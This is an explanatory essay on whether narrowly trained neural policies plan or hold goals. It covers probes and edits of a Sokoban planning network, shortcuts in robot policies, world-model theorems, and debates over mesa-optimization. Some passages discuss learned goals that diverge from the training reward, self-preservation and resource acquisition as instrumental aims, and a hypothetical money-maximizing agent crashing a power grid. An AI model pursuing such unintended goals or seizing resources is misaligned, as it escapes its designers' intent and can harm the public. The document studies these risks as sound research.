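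In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a successor on instructions that conflicted with the movements it had learned. The robot had been trained to clear tables by putting trash in a bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers told it to swap the two. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had only collected recordings of the reverse. π0.7 did much better than earlier models on both tasks, which a policy that replayed the usual movements would have failed.

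π0.7 also folded a T-shirt with a pair of arms for which the training data contained no laundry folding. These arms are longer and heavier, and stand at the sides of the table, so they need different movements to fold a shirt. The robot did as well as expert operators on their first attempts at controlling it. Reaching a familiar outcome with a different body is close to the practical test of blocking the usual route, and the policy passed it.

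Part of this flexibility comes from outside the policy. A separate image model can give π0.7 a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and it replaces the picture at least every four seconds. The policy then has to find movements that lead to that scene, which is much easier than working out what the scene should be. For some new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person first coached the robot step by step. In both cases, the picture or the coach supplies the outcome that guides the arm, and the whole system can pursue it even if the policy couldn't choose the steps alone.

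Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy attempts, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. They report that this made the model more robust by exposing it to a wider range of situations. Some of its recoveries may therefore be practiced responses, as with the self-play cars near the edge of the road.

The same model design can pursue an outcome or move to a memorized location, depending on what varied in its training, so the results in homes don't contradict the failures on LIBERO. For LIBERO, engineers train π0.5 further on a small set of tasks that repeat the same scenes, which makes the instruction largely redundant. The home version trained on data from about 100 homes, with the sink and dishes in different places in each.

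### Does the pretrained base reduce shortcuts?

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the starting network matters by training different models on the same recordings. The recordings showed two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, and the angles were then swapped. π0 attempted the task originally filmed from the current angle in 99 percent of the swapped trials, and π0.5 did so in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

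SmolVLA avoided the shortcut but still completed only 10 percent of the swapped trials. When the researchers replaced its pretrained base with an earlier version, it took the shortcut and did the wrong task in 45 percent of the swapped trials. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score of the bases on general image and language tests, but the policy built on it also often took the shortcut. Neither size nor general ability predicted which policies would follow the instruction.

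Pretraining on robot actions can make a policy more likely to use the instruction, but it doesn't reliably prevent the policy from following other cues when later training is narrow. In another simulator, the background color indicated the task. SmolVLA never followed the color, while a version whose action expert started from random weights followed it in every trial with swapped colors. But π0 and π0.5, which had also trained on large collections of robot data, followed the color every time.

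Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training. They added a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual features, and adjusted the visual part of the network to make this prediction harder. This keeps the visual features changing during training, so the instruction becomes a more consistent indicator of the task. In the test with swapped camera angles, π0's success rose from 0 to 48 percent, and it stopped taking the shortcut. The method was less reliable for π0.5, which still took the shortcut about 90 percent of the time in one of three training runs. All these experiments involved only two tasks at a time.

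The researchers also tested the method on a real robot that was told to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always went with the instruction "left", and a green cup without the towel went with "right". When the researchers swapped these cues, the version of SmolVLA with the earlier base followed them instead of the instruction in all 40 trials. After training with the added classifier, it followed the instruction in all 40.

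## Do narrowly trained networks plan internally?

A network that plans a route in advance can behave exactly like one that has a good rule for each step. For example, a robot arm that finds the sink in a new kitchen may have planned its route, or it may have learned which small movement usually works from each view and reached the sink one movement at a time. The self-play cars could also have driven without planning, because their input included precomputed distances. To tell whether a network plans, researchers have to look at what it computes before it acts.

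*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. It counts a system as planning if the system forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A self-driving car would meet all three conditions if its network represented a route to the station, predicted that roadworks would block it, and therefore took another route. Many researchers also require an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts what each action leads to. The paper accepts prediction by any method, because requiring a world model would rule out planning by definition in networks that lack one.

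### A network trained only on Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The player earns 1 point for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing, and loses a small amount for every step.

Bush and colleagues studied a design called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which has no explicit world model. It has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the Sokoban board and carries them over from one move to the next. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, without showing it any solutions, and it solved 97.3 percent of new levels.

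### Reading future moves

To look for a plan, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. One probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off a given square, or that the player never would. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

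"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate without finding a single push. The researchers therefore used the F1 score for each answer:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For the answer "left", precision is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that the probe labels "left". Averaged over the five answers, the box probe scored about 0.93 in the middle layer and the player probe about 0.86. Baseline probes, which were given the contents of the square instead of the network's activity, scored about 0.25 for the box and 0.23 for the player.

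That baseline is weak because one square reveals little about the rest of the board. When the researchers widened the view to a three-by-three patch, the box baseline rose to 0.52, while the probe of the network's activity rose only to 0.95. The large remaining gap between the two suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer, and the probe's small gain suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

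The network's plan seems to be more like a map marked with arrows than a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Probes for the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than their baselines.

### When a route is blocked

In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a short corridor to a target, a route that would have cut the player off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, which was the only target one of them could reach. The arrows for the other box then switched to a different target.

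Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often such revisions happen. In a broader test, they made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. Over the 15 ticks in those steps, the arrows became better at predicting what the network later did. But a plan can improve without any comparison of alternatives, so this result is weaker evidence that the network evaluates plans than the probe results are that it forms them.

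The arrows tended to extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, along several routes at once, until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that reduces computation because each search covers only part of the distance. With three choices at each of ten steps, a search from one end may have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches consider 2 × 3⁵ = 486 in total.

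### Editing the plan

A trained probe also shows how to change the plan. For each answer, it has a list of weights w, and adding these to the network's activity g at a square should make the network represent that answer there:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. They added "never" along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

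| Layer edited | Player takes long path | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrows therefore influence behavior, which is the third condition. The researchers kept suppressing the short route at every step, so part of the effect may come from blocking it. But they added only one arrow to the long route. In their published examples, the network then filled in the remaining arrows itself, which a stored habit of taking the short route wouldn't explain.

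They also found preliminary signs of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, a more common type of network that has no memory between moves. In that network, the arrows became more accurate from layer to layer within a single decision.

### What the network does with more time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC and tested it on harder levels. Giving the network six "thinking steps", in which it sees the opening position repeatedly but can't move, raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. Without this extra time, it failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and in those it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

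Early in a level, the network sometimes walked the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a penalty of 0.1 points. The arrows were less accurate when these circles began than at matched moments in other episodes (F1 of 51 percent against 68 percent), and they then improved faster. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. In versions trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, standing still replaced much of the circling. Most of the circling therefore seems to be a learned way of getting more computation before an irreversible push.

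Editing worked less well on hard levels than on the handmade ones. Editing the box arrows changed the player's action as intended in 49.3 percent of cases on average. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure was 82.5 percent. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. They found no representation of how good a plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense. That left the second of the three conditions in doubt.

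### How the weights build a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, found much of the planning mechanism in the weights. The three layers together have 96 channels, each storing one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value means a box on that square will be pushed down. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3 percent.

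The network builds a path in roughly this way:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate a few squares next to them.
2. Other weights copy this activity to the neighboring square in the same direction, forward from a box and backward from a target. Weaker weights start turns, so a path mostly turns only when it can't continue straight.
3. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the path and weaken it, so that an alternative can take over.
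4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the third step in a level where the network's first path ran into a wall. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network no longer backed out, and its planned route went through the wall. They tested the fourth step by cutting the connections between competing directions in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

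This is better evidence of evaluation than the examples of changing arrows. The weights encode where a push would move a box and which pushes are impossible, and the network drops paths that fail. But the network only compares activity levels locally, on a given square, and no part of the mechanism adds up the consequences of a complete plan. The network plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, though someone who requires a score for each whole plan could reasonably say that it does something simpler.

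The mechanism doesn't measure a path's length either, although the reward penalizes every step. It selects the path that connects first, a proxy that normally picks the shortest one. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left to build and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

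Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and that its goal differs from the training reward in this harmless way. They found similar structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Their account doesn't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

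### Larger boards

The network trained only on ten-by-ten boards, counting the surrounding wall, with four boxes. Its final stage accepts only that size, so in the 2024 study the researchers replaced it with probes that read the next action from the earlier layers. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, some with three to four times the area and number of boxes. Stored solutions to small boards would not have solved any of these levels.

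On a simple zigzag course, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed at 16, even with extra thinking steps. According to the 2025 study, it failed because activity fades as a path grows, and the training boards never required very long paths. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 squares wide and a different level on a 40-by-40 board. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor for the larger board, but its appendix shows a plan stuck in a loop at that setting.

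The network's success on larger boards with no further training is good evidence that it learned a general procedure. Its design helped, because a DRC applies the same weights at every square and the rules of Sokoban are also the same at every square. The structure of a network that steers a car from camera images doesn't match its task as closely.

### Look-ahead in chess

Earlier evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

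A simple probe could predict the player's next move after the current one with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. To test whether this information affected the current move, the researchers replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered board. Replacing the activity on the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the correct current move enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Replacing it on most other squares had a much smaller effect.

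The researchers did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this ability varies greatly with the position. Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead.

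This network learned from the results of an earlier model's search, so its training already favored moves that search had found. The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, so it is the better example of a network developing planning without being trained on search results.

### The cheese inside the maze network

A network can also represent an outcome and act on it without any sign of a plan. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse policies, which had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right five-by-five region of the maze. They found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network tracked the cheese.

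The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. They could also redirect the mouse by raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

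This policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby. Mini and colleagues describe these as context-dependent goals. Their experiments show that the network's representation of the cheese's position helps steer the mouse, but not that the network works out a route before moving.

### Inside robot policies

Some internal features of robot policies correspond to memorized trajectories, according to two 2026 studies cited by Gerigk and colleagues: *Not All Features Are Created Equal* by Grant, Zhao and Wang, and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* by Swann and colleagues. The instruction also had little effect when the scene's appearance already determined the behavior. On this evidence, a policy may be blending stored movements that it selects based on what the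 scene looks like. That would be consistent with the gripper closing on empty space.

In their own experiments with swapped camera angles, Gerigk and colleagues traced how the choice of task develops inside the network. They recorded the typical activity for each task in training, then measured which of the two the activity in a swapped trial resembled:

m = (distance to requested task − distance to task suggested by camera) / distance between the two

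If the activity is a distance of 3 from the correct task and 1 from the wrong task, and the two tasks are 4 apart, m is 0.5. A positive value means the activity is closer to the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of models and camera settings, m correlated strongly with how often the arm attempted the wrong task (rank correlation 0.83), even though the researchers computed m from the first moment of each trial, before the arm had moved.

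They then blocked one source of information at a time. Images pushed the activity toward the wrong task in the early layers of all three models they examined. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction. The analysis shows where the wrong choice arises but doesn't test whether the policy forms or evaluates a sequence of future movements.

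### What probes can miss

A probe can read information that the network barely uses. In the 2024 Sokoban study, one probe predicted which box the player would move next with an F1 score of 74 percent, but editing that information changed the player's action as intended in only 5.5 percent of cases. Similarly, after Gerigk and colleagues trained robot policies to stop following the camera angle, new probes could still identify the task from the visual features.

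A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. Researchers have to guess in advance what the network represents, and a linear probe can detect it only if it can be recovered from a weighted sum of the network's activations. The 2024 search for the value of a plan failed, but researchers later found, by studying the network's weights, that it did have a way of choosing between paths.

Editing a network provides stronger evidence, but a large edit can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the plan. The comparisons with random edits help rule this out, as do the chess and maze researchers' checks that similar changes elsewhere had less effect.

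### Planning without a wider goal

The Sokoban network shows that training on one narrow task can produce internal planning, but not that the network has a goal outside the puzzle. The plan researchers can read consists of pushes and steps on a grid, and they have found nothing in it about later levels, the reward itself, or whether the network keeps running. When a level becomes impossible to solve, the player walks in circles until time runs out.

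These experiments also don't show whether the network would plan toward the right outcome if a misleading feature had appeared alongside it in training. In Sokoban, the targets are exactly what the reward requires, and their positions varied between levels. If every training target had instead stood beside a blue wall, a network could have learned to plan paths toward blue walls, and it would then push boxes there along routes it had never practiced. Researchers could test for this by separating the targets from the blue walls in new levels. Because the paths grow backward from their destination, researchers could see where the arrows begin before the player moves.

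## When does a task require a policy to model the world?

The Sokoban network plans, but a policy can succeed at some tasks without planning or predicting anything. If it observes everything that matters and the rules never change, the best action depends only on the current situation. An optimal policy can then be a table that lists one action for each situation.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this for reaching a single target. They assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. To build the table, one starts from the target, finds every state from which some action might lead straight there, and writes down that action. One then does the same for the states from which an action might lead to those, and so on until every state has an entry.

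Suppose a warehouse robot with slippery wheels uses such a table to reach a loading bay. When it slips into the wrong aisle, it looks up the entry for that aisle and takes the action listed. With unlimited attempts, it arrives with probability 1. Filling in the table requires knowing where each action leads, but training can supply that knowledge, and the finished policy never has to work it out again. The robot can reach the bay through many different movements, yet the table contains only aisles and actions. If the managers move the bay, the robot still goes to the old location.

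The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior could generally arise without internal representations, because a system that can look again has little need to predict. Richens and colleagues argue that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 does not prove that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, though people often cite it as proof of this claim, which seems to contradict Brooks. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that takes one fixed action in every state also does this.

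### When the table gets too large

On an empty eight-by-eight Sokoban board, four identical boxes can occupy the squares in 635,376 ways, which leaves 60 squares for the player:

635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560

A table for one set of targets therefore needs about 38 million entries, although some are for unsolvable positions with a box stuck in a corner. Each entry is one of four moves, or 2 bits, so the table takes about 76 million bits, which a phone could easily store. But if the four targets can also be anywhere, the number of entries rises to about 24 trillion, and each arrangement of walls needs its own table.

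Storing the first table alone would take about 2.4 million 32-bit numbers. The network that Bush and colleagues studied carries only 2 × 3 × 32 × 64 = 12,288 numbers from one move to the next. For each of the 64 squares, each of its three layers passes on 32 numbers for its memory and 32 for its latest output. This count covers the network's working memory and not its weights, but the network uses the same weights for every layout. It also solved nearly all the new levels it met, and a table filled in during training would have no entries for those levels.

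This rules out a literal table, but it doesn't prove that a policy must plan, because a short rule can sometimes replace an enormous table. For example, if the player only had to walk to a marked square on an empty board, the rule "move toward the mark" would be enough.

### What favors learned search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes systems that training has optimized for something from systems that themselves optimize for something. All trained networks are in the first group, and mesa-optimizers, such as networks that search through possible plans, are also in the second.

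"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that varied environments and pressure toward compact solutions favor mesa-optimizers. If training has to find a separate answer for each of 100,000 layouts, each layout gets a tiny share of the training, whereas one search procedure can work for all of them. A search procedure can also take up far less of the network than the stored answers would.

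Sokoban fits this account, but CoinRun shows that the two conditions aren't sufficient. The CoinRun policy also trained on 100,000 varied levels with a network of limited size, yet a rule shorter than a search procedure explains what it did: "go right, and jump over or dodge whatever is in the way." Such a rule would often fail in Sokoban, where a push that looks good now can make the puzzle impossible many moves later. Variety and compactness seem to favor search mainly in tasks where no short rule does well.

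The comparison is loose, however, because the Sokoban network had a memory and could process each position three times before moving, while the CoinRun policy saw one frame at a time. The line between search and heuristics is also not sharp, since the Sokoban network picks whichever path connects first instead of measuring the paths. A cleaner experiment would train one network design on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 Sokoban layouts and check when plans appear.

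### How much one task reveals about the world

Even a table contains some information about its environment, because the best actions depend on what actions do. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much. They consider an observer who knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, and who then learns which policy is optimal there for one reward function. For any reward that isn't the same in every state, the observer gains exactly

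n log₂ m bits

The proof relies on a symmetry among the mⁿ possible tables. Swapping the effects of actions wherever two tables differ turns an environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is optimal. Each table is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which table is optimal rules out all but 1/mⁿ of them.

With three states and two actions, the observer gains 3 bits, but describing the environment fully takes 12 separate probabilities. An observer can therefore learn only part of the environment from a policy for one task. The result assumes that the policy is optimal, uses no randomness or memory, and observes the full state. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how a network stores the information, so the result applies to the table as much as to a planner.

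### Many goals require an accurate model

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for policies that can achieve many different goals. A policy in their theorem receives a goal as input, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the policy must succeed nearly as often as the best possible policy would:

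P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible P(success))

Here δ is the failure rate. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules must stay the same, and every state must be reachable from every other. The policy observes the full state and doesn't act at random.

Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the policy goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate p̂ with an error of at most

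|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. A tester asks it to flash a green or red light and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it flashed green and the door opens at most k times, or if it flashed red and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only decision is which light to flash. When k is 10 it should flash red, and when k is 50 it should flash green. The value of k at which it switches, about 30, reveals the probability. A robot with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

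Each push adds two subgoals (getting to the door, and the result of the push), and the light adds one, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.51 at depth 3, 0.051 at depth 201 and 0.005 at depth 20,001. Making the goals a hundred times longer cuts the bound to about a tenth. For long goals, the bound is small even if the policy is unreliable. At depth 20,001, a policy that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy has an error of at most 0.015.

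The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the door opens once in 1,000 pushes, the permitted error at depth 201 is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability of its opening. A policy could meet the theorem's conditions at that depth while treating the event as impossible, which matters for a car that must cope with rare dangers.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. As they increased the agents' training experience from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error at depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But because these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, the experiment shows only that an outsider can recover a model from behavior, not that a network without a built-in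 model would develop one.

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in their title to mean that someone could reconstruct the probabilities from the policy's choices. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that a policy uses a model to plan.

### Looking one step ahead

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if a policy only has to achieve goals immediately after its first action, its choices place no limits on any single probability, even if the policy is optimal for every such goal.

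A one-step policy's choices reveal which action is most likely to achieve the goal, but not how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a car brakes when its goal is to be stationary a moment later. Braking might work 90 percent of the time and coasting 20 percent, or both might work 5 percent of the time. Braking is optimal in either case. The policy can still carry the n log₂ m bits that Harwood and colleagues calculate, provided every state is a possible starting point, but those bits consist only of comparisons between actions.

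"One step" describes the goals here, not how the policy chooses its actions. The warehouse robot reaches a distant loading bay by following its table, without looking ahead. Although the bay is distant, the robot's goal has a depth of only one, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that depth.

### Randomness and hidden information

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random and don't see the full state. The failure rate must then be below one half, because a policy allowed to fail more often could flip a coin between the two bets and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that for policies that don't act at random, choices between two sequences are enough, so the policy needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

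The extension applies even if all states look the same to the policy, which could then achieve a goal without any sign that it had done so. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so after placing its bet the policy can move at random until it has made enough attempts. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal policy might need no knowledge of the hidden states. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

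### Changed environments require causal knowledge

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns changes in the environment rather than new goals. The paper describes an environment as a network of causes and effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent knows what has changed and makes one decision. The theorem assumes that this decision does not alter anything else that affects the outcome, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

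Suppose the agent's expected score stays within δ of the best possible after every change that sets or shifts variables without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. For almost all environments, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The model is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak causal links.

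*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition that an agent can keep control of an outcome despite disturbances only if it accounts for the outcome's causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a highway operator decides whether to switch on an ice warning. Warning scores 1 if there is ice and −1 if there isn't, while leaving the sign off scores 0. Frost causes ice with an unknown probability p. A tester announces that there will be frost with probability q, and that otherwise a crew will dry the road completely. The expected score for warning is

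q(2p − 1) − (1 − q)

The operator should switch on the sign when this is above zero. If the operator switches from "off" to "on" at q = 0.625, then 2p − 1 = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, so p = 0.8. The tester has so learned how often frost causes ice by watching only the sign. By forcing other variables in turn, the tester can learn which ones affect which.

Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed one. If two things always change together, a policy can often plan well without information about which causes the other, until somebody changes one separately.

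### A driver trained for one task

The car in the pedestrian-crossing example meets few of these assumptions. A wrecked car can't return to the road, so not every state is reachable from every other. The car's cameras also don't show everything, although Cifuentes's extension might deal with that.

The larger problem is the narrow range of goals. A lookup table can be enough to reach a single destination. A list of waypoints makes the sequence longer, but the proof requires competence at goals about how often something happens, such as "enter this junction 100 times and be cut off at most 30 times". Other sets of goals might also require a world model, as Richens and colleagues expect, but driving to a destination in one town probably doesn't.

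The 2024 theorem doesn't yet cover driving, because a car's actions change the traffic around it. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it to such tasks, but even then it would apply only to a driver that copes with a very wide range of changes. PlanT 2.0 swerved for cones that weren't in its way, and other driving models crashed when the road was blocked, so the theorem gives no reason to think they encode an accurate causal model. Gigaflow's policy comes closer, since it handles many destinations, vehicle sizes and reward weights, but that is still far less variation than either theorem requires.

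A single-task driver may still have a world model. The theorems describe conditions under which a policy must encode one, but a policy can also learn one without meeting those conditions. The Sokoban network was trained on a single task, yet its weights encode where a push will move a box.

A world model wouldn't by itself give the car a goal. In the 2025 theorem, the goal is a separate input, and the tester must know it to recover the model from the policy's choices. Richens and Everitt prove that the same causal model is enough to find the best decisions however the outcomes it covers are scored. A car that seeks the painted line and a car that protects the pedestrian could therefore use the same predictions of how far the car will slide on a wet road and where the pedestrian will step next. An investigator who found those predictions inside the network would still have to move the line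 away from the pedestrian to learn which one the car was stopping for.

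## Does narrow training rule out agency?

Some writers argue that a system trained for limited tasks has no reason to develop wider aims, however capable it becomes. This claim is more serious than the complaint that a driving network is just a program, because it allows for skill, flexible behavior and even an accurate model of the world. Drexler bases it on what tasks require (*Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019), while Jebari and Lundborg base it on where desires come from (*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*).

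### Tasks that end

Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a sentence or designing a machine part, instead of a mind with purposes of its own. His case against wider goals has four premises:

- Practical tasks are limited in scope and duration, or designers can make them so.
- In a limited task, pursuing longer-term aims such as self-preservation or acquiring resources brings no net benefit and wastes effort.
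- If designers count computing and side effects as costs, training tends to remove abilities and plans that the task doesn't need.
- Reward guides the training process and isn't something the trained system values.

Drexler concludes that even a superintelligent system could do such tasks without open-ended aims. This is weaker than saying that it couldn't develop them. He calls the unintended emergence of troublesome agents a real concern. He also warns about giving a reinforcement learning system internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into an account, since the system might profit by crashing a power grid.

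A task can have a narrow subject without being limited in Drexler's sense. He recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a program trying to play the best possible game of chess could turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A translation program differs because its goal extends no further than translating the sentence it is given.

Suppose a delivery robot can spend ten minutes fetching a better battery that makes each delivery one minute faster. The detour loses nine minutes if the robot's objective covers only the next delivery, but saves 90 minutes if it covers the next 100. Many useful jobs, such as keeping a city's traffic moving, are more like the 100 deliveries. Drexler would divide such jobs into limited pieces, but designers may not do so.

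Acquiring a resource can also be useful within a short task. The Sokoban network sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, apparently to gain computing time, even though every step lowers its reward. This is a small version of the behavior that Drexler considers wasteful, but it helps the network solve the puzzle and ends when the puzzle does.

Optimizing a system for one task can limit its other abilities. Drexler's example is a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers optimized it for speed. But training can penalize a system only for what it does during training. The CoinRun policy never had a chance to run past a coin during training, so a penalty for doing so would have had no effect. Pressure to use less compute also doesn't favor the intended goal over an equally simple proxy. Policies built on pretrained networks start with abilities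 that their task doesn't need.

The premise about reward is well supported, and it is consistent with Turner's argument that training doesn't necessarily produce a system that seeks reward. Drexler adds that researchers who trained agents on several Atari games couldn't simply add up the games' scores. They had to keep adjusting the scores to produce useful training signals, which suggests that the scores didn't measure what the agents valued.

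However, this premise makes it harder to infer a system's goal from its task. If the system doesn't value the reward, a limited reward doesn't guarantee a limited goal. The maze-running mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese but learned to seek the corner. Its goal still concerned a place in the maze, and those experiments give no evidence that unintended goals tend to be broader than intended ones.

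### Where desires come from

Jebari and Lundborg define an agent as desiring an outcome if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that outcome about. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behavior in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that salad is nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, desires only to arrange the pieces into a winning position. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, they say, it would try to persuade people to play.

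One argument is that observing the world can confirm a belief but not a desire. Looking out of the window can show someone that it is raining, but not that they should want rain. New desires must therefore come from existing desires or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A desire derived from an existing one can't be more productive than its source. AlphaZero can derive a desire to move a pawn from its desire to win, but not a desire to make paper clips. A specialized system therefore can't turn itself into a general agent.

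Jebari and Lundborg accept that narrow systems can be agents, and they count even a thermostat as a very specialized one. If their argument is right, a narrow agent can't broaden its own desires without outside help.

But training is outside help, since a separate algorithm adjusts the network's weights. Jebari and Lundborg compare natural selection to a programmer because it shapes animals from outside, and reinforcement learning shapes a network in much the same way. Their argument doesn't restrict how productive training can make the network's desires. It applies to changes a finished system makes to itself, and a frozen policy doesn't change itself.

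A system that keeps learning after deployment is a harder case for them. If the learning algorithm is part of the system, the system can acquire dispositions that its earlier desires didn't produce. If the algorithm counts as external, the outside influence continues for as long as the system learns. They might reply that the reward sets the limits, since they point out that an AI punished for losing at chess would need reprogramming to learn Tetris. The reward does set those limits, but it doesn't determine what the system learns to pursue.

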